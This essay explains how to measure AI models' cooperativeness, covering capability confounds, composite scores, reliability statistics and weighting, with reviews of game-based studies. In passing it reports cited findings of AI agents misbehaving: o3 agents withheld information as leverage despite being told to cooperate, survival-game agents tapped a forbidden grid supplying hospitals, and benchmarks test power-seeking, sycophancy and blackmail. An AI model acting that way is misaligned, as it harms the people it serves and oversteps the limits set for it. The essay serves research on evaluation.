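AI models differ greatly in ability, and ability affects how a model plays every game. General capability, meaning whatever a model's scores on many different ability tests have in common, is therefore a possible confound. Two kinds of cooperation could be correlated across models just because both depend on it.

### Ability can raise or lower cooperation

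A capable model is less likely to misread the rules, better at keeping track of its partner's moves, and more likely to notice that cooperating benefits it when a game repeats. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes simulations in which AI agents harvest a shared resource that runs out if they take too much. Models that made the resource last longer also did better on four tests of the skills involved, such as calculating how much the group could safely take. Scores on each test alone accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in how long the resource survived.

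In a one-shot game, however, a capable model may calculate that defecting earns more. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a public goods game with and without step-by-step reasoning. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered the contribution rate by 58%.

More reasoning doesn't always have this effect, even within a single model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-round public goods game in which seven copies of a model could join a group that punished and rewarded its members. Ordinary models contributed 14 to 19 of their 20 tokens on average, and reasoning models 5 to 13. But when they raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Its behavior was also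 more erratic at high effort than at low. The share of high contributors rose from 0% to 66%, and the share of free riders from 7% to 30%.

### Holding capability constant

A partial correlation estimates how closely two behaviours, *x* and *y*, would be related among models of equal capability, *c*:

(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xc</sub> × *r*<sub>yc</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xc</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yc</sub>²))

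The product in the numerator is the correlation that capability alone would produce. The denominator rescales what remains after that product is subtracted, because each behaviour varies less once capability is held constant.

Suppose two behaviours correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.6. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them. Controlling for capability therefore gives a partial correlation of (0.5 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22, which is less than half the original correlation.

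The two behaviours could also be uncorrelated while one correlates with capability at 0.6 and the other at −0.6. For example, more capable models might cooperate more in a long-running game, because they are better at working out that this raises their payoff, and give less in a one-shot game, because they are better at working out that giving lowers it. The partial correlation between the two behaviours, controlling for capability, would then be 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. Among equally capable models, those that cooperate more in the first game would also tend to give more in the second, but differences in capability hide this when all the models are compared together.

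A confound such as capability can create a general factor or conceal one. Suppose four behaviours each correlate with capability at 0.6 and have nothing else in common. Every pair will then correlate at 0.36, and a one-factor model will fit perfectly, even though the factor is capability rather than cooperativeness. The first principal component will explain 52% of the variance, and the correlations will be higher than the 0.2 or 0.25 typical of people's cooperative choices.

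The eight models that Li and Shirado tested allow a rough check of whether capability explains the pattern, if being a reasoning model is taken as a crude substitute for capability. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlated with contributions to the group fund at 0.99, and the correlation is the same after controlling for whether a model is a reasoning model. Among both the ordinary and the reasoning models, Claude nearly always cooperated and DeepSeek seldom or never did. The same control lowers the correlations between dictator giving and the other two games from 0.35 and 0.46 to −0.11 and −0.05, so that modest link may come entirely from reasoning models being less generous in all three games.

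Eight models from four developers are too few to show whether general capability explains the pattern. Even a study of 25 unrelated models would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.22, and an 80% chance would require about 160 models.

Controlling for a poor measure of capability also removes only part of the confounding. In the example where the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.22, suppose that half of the variance in the capability score is noise. The score's correlation with each behaviour drops from 0.6 to 0.42, and the partial correlation is 0.39 instead of 0.22. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for evidence of a cooperative trait.

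### Is one capability score enough?

Most of the variation in models' benchmark scores lies along one dimension. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% usually attributed to general intelligence in people. But it found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, so the 90% depends partly on which five benchmarks were used.

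The number of factors is less certain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, which found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The factors were correlated, so the result is compatible with a general ability that has distinct parts.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the standard test for the number of factors supported only one. However, three factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than its average score on the other benchmarks did. This was true for linear prediction methods, which worked best, but not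 for methods based on decision trees. A single capability score is therefore a reasonable control, though it may miss skills that matter in games, such as planning over many rounds.

Newer models also tend to be more capable. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor. If a study includes both old and new models, two behaviours that developers happened to change over the same period will correlate with capability and with each other. Zhu recommends comparing models released around the same time. In a study of cooperation, this would remove much of the variation in both capability and training methods, so researchers couldn't tell which of the two had mattered.

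Capability doesn't seem to be the main source of the differences in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that a model's developer explained more of the variance in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

### Safety scores that track capability

AI safety researchers have already had to deal with this confound. In *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, and it explained 70.8% of the variance in those results. They then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The table shows four of these correlations, and higher safety scores always mean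 safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse on the two tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues describe the negative correlations between capability and behaviour as low, which makes sense for their purpose, because nobody can pass off a more capable model as safer on a test where capable models do worse. But the correlations are strong enough to substantially confound comparisons between the tests. If ethical knowledge and resistance to sycophancy were related only through capability, they would still correlate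 at about −0.55.

Ren and colleagues also list the argument that smarter AI will be more moral because more intelligent people tend to be more prosocial. Their results give little support for extending that pattern to models.

More recent work finds that the link with capability depends on the behaviour measured and the models included. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16.

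Correlations from only a few models can be badly misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour as harmless and not completing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

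One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one of the least capable. Games have the same problem, because a model that can't work out how to exploit its partner will look cooperative.

### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish models that can't help from models that won't. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked together for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. Agents could make unlimited requests, send information and submit finished tasks, all at no cost.

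An agent kept its own copy of any information it sent, and its revenue depended only on the tasks it submitted itself, so sharing neither helped nor hurt it. Even a selfish agent therefore had no reason to refuse a request, unlike a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma, who has a reason to defect. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. The best policy was to ask for any missing information, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks immediately, which completed about 204 tasks.

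To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece of information and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for information and submit tasks. The table shows the percentage of the 204 tasks completed.

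| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Sharing automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

By this test, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini were able but unwilling, Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing but not very able, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored poorly on both. Willingness and ability scores correlate at about −0.17 across the eight models, so there is no sign that willingness just reflects ability.

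Yadav and colleagues also found no significant correlation (0.16) between the number of tasks a model completed and its general capability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's votes. But with eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong effect in either direction remains possible. More strikingly, o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini.

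The agents' written thoughts support the diagnosis for o3. About 39% of o3's thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, the agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules didn't involve bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such thoughts.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage, and when nothing was automated it answered 95% of requests. Its output fell from 50% to 17% only when the system began making requests for it. If unwillingness had been the problem, automating the requests shouldn't have lowered output so much.

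Overload could explain part of the drop. With requests automated, o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, compared with 95% before. GPT-5 Mini submitted 71% and o3 submitted 43%. An agent loses revenue when it doesn't submit a finished task, so neither selfishness nor spite towards the others explains this well. The test of willingness therefore also measures ability to some extent.

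Low output can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. GPT-5 Mini answered 65% of the automated requests. If a task needs four pieces and each request independently has a 65% chance of being answered, all four pieces will arrive only 18% of the time.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes: telling agents the best policy, paying them $1,000 for each piece they shared (a tenth of what a task earned), and hiding public messages, the other agents' revenues and each agent's own earlier reasoning.

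They conclude that clear instructions help models that lack ability, while payment helps those that are unwilling. The results for o3 fit this well. Payment raised its output by 191%, from 34 tasks to 100, and instructions raised it by 83%. But GPT-5 Mini, supposedly also unwilling, gained more from instructions (99%) than from payment (75%). o3-mini gained similar amounts from all three changes: 25% from instructions, 20% from payment and 29% from hiding information.

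The instructions also told agents to send information to anyone who asked, so they didn't test ability alone. A model that had treated sharing as optional might change its behaviour without becoming more competent. Still, inability doesn't easily explain why a small payment had a large effect on o3, since the payment didn't make the task easier.

Hiding information had the most varied effects. GPT-4.1 Mini more than doubled its output, though only from 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing one another's revenues makes some models competitive and helps others coordinate. This change hid several things at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

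### When ability is part of being a good partner

Removing the effect of capability isn't always right, because an agent that wants to preserve a fishery but can't calculate a safe catch may still destroy it. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats intent and ability as separate traits that agents should infer about a partner. In its versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the partner sometimes fails to carry out the action it chose, so a player has to judge both the partner's intentions and its ability to act on them.

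Suppose a model's score on each of two joint tasks loads 0.6 on ability and 0.5 on willingness, and that ability and willingness are uncorrelated. The two scores then correlate at 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. With ability held constant, the correlation is 0.25/0.64, or 0.39. The 0.61 is more useful for choosing a model for a team, because a good score on one task predicts a good score on the other whatever the cause, while testing whether willingness is a single trait requires the 0.39.

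The same adjustment can mislead that researcher if training improves ability and willingness together. For example, a developer might train models to follow instructions more carefully, which could raise their benchmark scores and also make them share information when told to. Capability would then partly reflect the training that made the models cooperative, so holding it constant would remove some of the differences in willingness that the researcher wanted to study. A partial correlation can't distinguish this case from one where capability merely helps models understand the games, so researchers need experiments that separate the two.

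### Comparing the controls

Comprehension checks are the easiest control to add. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six copies of a model each had 40 units and ten rounds to build a shared pool of 120. If they fell short, there was a stated probability that they would lose all the units they had kept. Reaching the target pays more on average than keeping everything only if that probability is above one half. When asked separately, three of the five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) usually recognised which choice would pay more. Yet in the game they contributed almost the same amount whether the risk of loss was low or high.

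Strong caution could explain that, but not the contributions models made when the risk was zero. Contributing then cost the player money and helped nobody, yet four of the five models still paid in 18 to 37 of their 40 units. When the researchers told the models that only their own cash mattered, Claude's contribution fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4. These two models could evidently act on the payoffs, so their earlier contributions weren't due to an inability to follow the game. Those contributions can't have reflected concern for the other players' earnings either. A model may simply have a habit of paying an equal share, which a comprehension check won't remove.

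The harmony game, in which cooperating is always the best choice, tests a model's understanding of the incentives through its behaviour instead of through questions. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found differences even among the reasoning models, which passed this test. In the last round of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, some of them continued to cooperate and others systematically defected.

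Comparing matched pairs of models controls for more differences. The cleanest comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off, as Li and Shirado did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning lowered its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only from 100% to 96%, and its dictator giving from 41% to 32%. Google's ordinary and reasoning models differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma, but they were separate models that may also have been trained differently. Even a perfectly matched pair can't show how much of the variation between models comes from ability, because it measures only the effect of reasoning on one model.

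Researchers would not need to adjust for skill if a task required almost none. The information-sharing task requires little, but agents still had to manage many requests and submit their work on time. A simpler version would give an agent one piece of information and one request for it, with no other tasks to complete. Researchers could check that the agent can send the information, then vary whether sharing raises, lowers or doesn't affect its payoff. If the models that refuse to share when it doesn't affect their payoff also contribute less in other games, differences in skill would be an unlikely explanation.

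## What does a single cooperativeness score measure?

A developer could test an AI model on giving, reciprocity and restraint from spite, then publish the average of the three results as a cooperativeness score. The score might estimate a trait that affects all three behaviours, or it might just combine unrelated measurements, like an average of a person's height and bank balance. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show whether such a trait exists.

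### Reflective and formative scores

A reflective measure treats the behaviours as effects of a trait, as the one-factor model does. Each indicator, meaning each behaviour that goes into the score, has its own equation:

indicator = loading × trait + error

A formative measure has a single equation, which defines the score:

score = *w*₁ × giving + *w*₂ × reciprocity + *w*₃ × restraint from spite

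The researcher chooses the weights, *w*, and the equation doesn't require a trait to exist. Similarly, the total price of a basket of groceries depends on the prices of the bread, milk and eggs in it but doesn't determine them.

| Practical test | Reflective measure | Formative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Must the indicators correlate? | Yes, because one trait affects them all | No |
| Can a researcher drop one without changing what the score means? | Yes, at some cost in precision | No, because the indicators define the score |
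| Does a change in the trait move every indicator? | Yes, in proportion to the loadings | There is no separate trait to change |

If four games reflect one trait and each pair of games correlates at 0.4, their average correlates with the trait at 0.85. Dropping any one game lowers that correlation only to 0.82, so the average still measures much the same thing. Dropping eggs from a price index, by contrast, changes what the index measures, because it now tracks the price of a different basket of goods.

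In 1991 Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox examined five common rules for building measures, including the rule that good indicators correlate with one another. They argued that researchers can't apply any of the five without qualification until they state how the indicators relate to the thing measured. For example, the commentary on the study by Böckler and colleagues left out punishment partly because measures of prosociality should correlate positively. That is a good reason if prosociality is a trait that causes the measures, but if it is a label for several ways of benefiting others, leaving one out changes what the score measures.

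Correlations can't decide between the two models, because overlapping processes can make indicators correlate without a common cause. Experiments are more informative. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone say that the most important evidence about what an instrument measures is what causes the variation it detects, and that researchers often fail to ask about this. A human score that combines giving and punishment does badly on this test, because promising people time with puppies made them more generous but not more punitive. For Llama-3.1-8B, a reflective score built around the steering direction would have to count refusing a low ultimatum offer as a sign of the trait, because steering the model towards generosity also made it require larger offers before accepting.

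### Is a formative score a measurement at all?

Some methodologists object to formative measurement, which treats measures as causes of the construct. Edwards (2011), in *The fallacy of formative measurement*, argues that the approach relies on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are hard to defend. One difficulty is that a gift of 40 points recorded in a game is evidence about a player, but recording it can't cause the player to be cooperative. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007) advises researchers to choose reflective measures, which are treated as effects of the construct, whenever they can.

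*Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2015) criticises psychologists for adopting reflective models too automatically, but also objects to the word "measurement" when the indicators are causes. For instance, how much someone smokes, drinks and exercises may help to predict their health without being a measurement of it.

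A researcher can answer these objections by defining the cooperativeness score as the average of three behaviours. The score then summarises those behaviours and isn't meant to measure a hidden quantity behind them. But this means it can't explain them. It would be circular to say that a model gives because it is cooperative when giving makes up a third of the score.

Assuming that scores reflect a single trait can also lead to errors. In *Worse than measurement error* (2019), Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom show that a common-factor model can badly distort estimates when no common factor produced the data, even if the model fits perfectly. A simple composite sometimes does better.

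This could happen with AI models. Suppose four kinds of cooperation all correlate at 0.2 with each other, and each correlates at 0.2 with how well teams of the same AI model perform. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly and gives a correlation of 0.45 between "cooperativeness" and team performance, while the average of the four behaviours correlates with performance at only 0.32. The factor model's figure is higher because it treats everything the behaviours don't share as noise. That is reasonable for a person's single choice, which is noisy, but much less so for an AI model's average over several hundred trials, where most of what the behaviours don't share is probably a stable feature of how the model plays each game. If the four behaviours affect performance separately, 0.32 is the correct figure.

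### Why a good reliability figure isn't enough

Researchers often defend adding up several measures by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a reliability statistic for which many accept 0.7 or more. For *k* standardised indicators with an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose a score totals six indicators, three of giving and three of punishment. Indicators in the same group correlate at 0.8, and indicators in different groups are uncorrelated. Of the 15 pairs, 6 correlate at 0.8 and 9 at zero, so the average correlation is 0.32. Alpha is 1.92/2.6, or 0.74. A reader who saw only this alpha might wrongly conclude that the total measured one thing.

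Omega hierarchical is a better statistic for this purpose. It comes from a bifactor model and gives the share of the variance in the total score that is due to the general factor:

(sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total score

The example has no general factor, so omega hierarchical is zero. The two group factors are unrelated, but together they account for 92% of the variance in the total score, so the total precisely measures a mixture of the two.

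The table keeps the correlations within each group at 0.8 and changes those between the groups.

| Correlation between the groups | Cronbach's alpha | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Alpha can mislead in the same way with real data. Based on their loadings, the eight cooperative decisions in the German study by Chierchia and colleagues would have an alpha of about 0.74. Adding the four punishing decisions to the total lowers alpha only to about 0.68, even though the score then includes an unrelated kind of behaviour.

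Omega hierarchical depends on the bifactor model being right, and estimates from 25 AI models would be very rough. It also doesn't show what the general factor is. In the earlier example, where only capability links the four behaviours, omega hierarchical would be 0.69, but the general factor would be capability rather than cooperativeness.

A low alpha is not a defect in an openly formative score, because the score's parts don't have to correlate. Researchers should instead check whether each model gets a similar score on a new set of trials.

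### How weights decide a ranking

Two agents with different strengths can change places when the weights change.

| | Giving | Reciprocity | Restraint from spite | Equal weights | Giving counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Agent A scores 0.4 higher than the other agent on giving and 0.5 lower on reciprocity, so its overall score is higher whenever giving has more than 1.25 times the weight of reciprocity. The agents score equally on restraint from spite, so the weight on that measure can't change their order.

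Rankings based on real scores can also depend on how the measures are weighted. In the developer averages from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Meta's model ranks last of seven on cooperation but first on trust. It ranks fourth on the plain average of the two when both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's first place depends much less on the weights. Its models score higher on both measures than those of the five developers other than Meta, so no positive weights could put any of those five ahead. Trust would have to count about 18 times as much as cooperation for Meta to overtake Anthropic.

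Even with equal weights, an indicator on which models differ more has more influence on the ranking. In the same study, the range of cooperation scores was about three times as wide as the range of coordination scores, so a plain average of the two would mostly rank models by cooperation. Rescaling each indicator so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1 would roughly triple the influence of coordination relative to cooperation, and a reader might not notice that this changes the weights.

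Including two similar indicators also gives extra weight to whatever they share. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 models on six ability tests, two of which correlated at 0.96. Removing one of that pair hardly changed the overall order, but the leader dropped to fourth. Moderate random changes to the weights put a different model on top 19% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

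When the parts of an overall score are reweighted, most of the changes in rank are usually among models that were already close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that changing which questions count left overall rankings stable in four of five benchmarks, though near-tied models swapped places more often than random changes would explain. Ability tests correlate strongly, which limits how much the weights can matter. Kinds of cooperation correlate more weakly in people, and if that is also true of AI models, their cooperation rankings will depend more on the weights.

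### Does punishing a defector raise the score?

A cooperativeness score depends on whether each behaviour counts for or against an agent, as well as how much weight it gets. Suppose two agents both score 0.6 on giving and 0.6 on repaying trust, but one punishes 90% of cheats and the other 10%. If punishment counts in an agent's favour and the three measures are averaged equally, the frequent punisher scores 0.70 and the other 0.43. If punishment counts against an agent, the two scores swap, and if it is left out, the agents tie.

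In a reflective model, the sign of a measure's loading is estimated from the data, and human studies disagree about whether the loading for punishment is positive or negative. In a formative score, whoever designs the score chooses the sign by judging what is good. Someone who wants an agent to protect a shared resource may want it to punish cheats, while someone who worries about agents escalating conflicts may not. Either could reasonably subtract points for punishing generous contributors, but would then need to score the two kinds of punishment separately.

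Continuing to cooperate with a partner who exploits you raises the same difficulty. *SODE* (2026), a framework for studying social behaviour in AI agents, measures how much less often an agent cooperates after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. An agent whose rate falls from 90% to 5% scores 0.85, and one whose rate falls from 95% to 90% scores 0.05. *SODE* treats the low score as a failure to adapt. The second agent would look much better than the first on a plain cooperation rate.

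Some benchmarks reward selfish play. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, averaged the scores of 13 models, all from 2023 and 2024, over eight games. A model earns full marks for contributing nothing to the public good, and for ordering the expensive dish in the "diner's dilemma", where a group splits the bill and everyone would be better off if all ordered the cheap one. This scoring makes sense because they set out to test strategic skill, but anyone who used the total as a cooperation score would be counting these two games backwards. The table shows what happens if both are reversed.

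| Model | Published score and rank | Score and rank with two games reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.8 (1st) | 60.8 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 (2nd) | 66.3 (1st) |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 65.9 (3rd) | 56.2 (9th) |
| Qwen-2 72B | 56.7 (7th) | 61.4 (3rd) |

Even with two games' scores reversed, the total isn't a good measure of cooperation, because the other games include guessing numbers and a shooting contest. Across the 13 models, selfishness in one reversed game correlates with selfishness in the other at about −0.36, whereas a shared trait should make the correlation positive. With so few models, several of them closely related, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

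### Composite scores for AI agents

Several recent benchmarks combine cooperative or social behaviours into one number. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports a "Combined Prosocial Rate" for agents in a survival game. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores 11 models and 50 people on social behaviour in 24 games. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) has a "Coordination Score" for teams of agents, and *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) averages how willing models say they are to help. The last column of the table is inferred from how each score works.

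| Score | What it adds up | Weights | Model it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Prosocial Rate | Transfers of power to others, plus messages and invitations, per turn | 1 each | Formative |
| *M3-BENCH* overall score | Actions, stated reasoning and communication | One third each | Formative |
| Coordination Score | Ratings of communication and of planning | One half each | Formative |
| Average prosociality | Stated willingness to help in six scenarios | Equal | Closer to reflective, because the ratings stand for a general tendency |

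In the survival game, four copies of a model had 13 turns, and each agent lost a unit of power per turn. An agent took one action per turn, such as drawing on a shared battery, giving power to another agent, talking, or tapping a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The Combined Prosocial Rate is the share of turns that agents spent giving power or talking, regardless of what they said.

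Without special instructions, the models hardly ever gave anything, so their scores come almost entirely from messages. With a medium level of resources, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 without making a single transfer. Qwen 2.5 72B scored about the same (0.53) when it had more resources and extra instructions about guilt and connection, but its agents made 19 transfers per simulation. The score also ignores harm. At the medium level, Llama's agents used the hospital grid five times per simulation and Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents used it less than once, yet Claude scored only 0.15. Mohammadi and Yavari report transfers, messages and use of the grid separately, and those figures are far more informative than the combined score.

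The Coordination Score also rewards agents for talking. Its communication part is zero if they send no messages, so a silent team can't score above 2.5, even with a perfect 5 for planning.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie and colleagues are more careful. They state a direction for each indicator and put all the indicators on a common scale before averaging. When a game doesn't allow communication, actions and reasoning each count for half. The table shows average scores over the four difficulty levels, with a plain average in the last column.

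| | Actions | Reasoning | Communication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 pro | 88.0 | 93.4 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| People | 83.0 | 80.4 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 85.3 | 94.2 | 68.5 | 82.7 |

People and DeepSeek's model have almost the same average, although people communicated much better and the model reasoned much better. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning and communication, including its own in the top row, so those columns partly reflect its standards. Xie and colleagues report that scores from a different judge led to the same main findings.

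Xie and colleagues also tried four other sets of weights. The top three models stayed the same, and the rank correlations with the original order were 0.85 to 0.93, which means roughly two to four of the 55 pairs of models changed places. The ranking therefore changed little across these weights, but the total measures more than cooperation. It also covers planning ahead, modelling other players and success at simplified poker. It depends on following instructions too, because a model that omits its explanation gets zero for reasoning in that game. Xie and colleagues say that a higher score isn't always better, and recommend looking at the three parts side by side.

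The willingness ratings have a different weakness, which is that a model's description of its own kindness poorly predicts what it does. GPT-3.5 scored highest, above the human participants, so that result is weak evidence of how it would act.

### One score, a profile or a score for one job

A profile reports each behaviour separately. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) does this for AI agents that help with civic work. It rates each answer from 1 to 5 for cooperative usefulness and, separately, for how much it helps someone manipulate others. Subtracting one rating from the other would give the same score, zero, to an answer rated 1 on both scales and an answer rated 5 on both, even though a developer would need to respond to them very differently.

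In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether a profile of separate scores on six games predicts how models work together. They had 41 open-weight models play the games. Teams of copies of one model then analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, in 17,388 simulations. Another model rated the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

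The table shows the estimated difference in each rating for a model one standard deviation higher on a behaviour, after controlling for the other games, model size and three ability tests.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the least hard-working player sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions to the player's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
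| Withdrawals from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a shared resource when others can impose penalties | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Only withdrawals from the shared pool are associated in the same direction with all three outcomes (quality, accuracy and completeness). Contributing to one's own group, for example, is associated with higher quality but lower accuracy and completeness. No single set of weights could combine these games into a score that predicts every kind of success.

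The individual estimates may be unreliable. An effect of 0.651 is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and the version of the game with penalties has an almost equally large effect in the opposite direction. If models that take a lot in one version also take a lot in the other, the two effects are hard to separate. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 0.13 in quality. The published margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate evidence even though game behavior varies only between the 41 models.

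The changing signs also illustrate a general problem with formative scores. The games themselves don't determine the weights, so a researcher must choose them or estimate them from some outcome. Estimated weights make the score a prediction of that outcome. For example, the score that best predicted complete reports would subtract points for contributing to the group, and few people would call that score a measure of cooperativeness.

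A single score can help a firm pick an agent for a particular job even if it combines behaviours with different causes. Suppose the firm loses $300 for each point an agent falls short on giving and $200 for each point on reciprocity. Agent A is then worth $280 and agent B $260, so the firm should choose A. If both shortfalls cost $200 per point, B is worth $220 and A $200, so it should choose B. The firm needs to know only that the agent will act on the job as it did in the tests, not whether the two behaviours share a cause.

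A single general score is easier to justify when omega hierarchical is high and the general factor doesn't just reflect capability, or when one model is better than another on every part. Otherwise, a profile of separate scores should be the default. Developers who want a single score could also publish its parts, their signs and weights, and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. For example, agent A ranks above agent B when giving has more than 1.25 times the weight of reciprocity, and below B when it has less.
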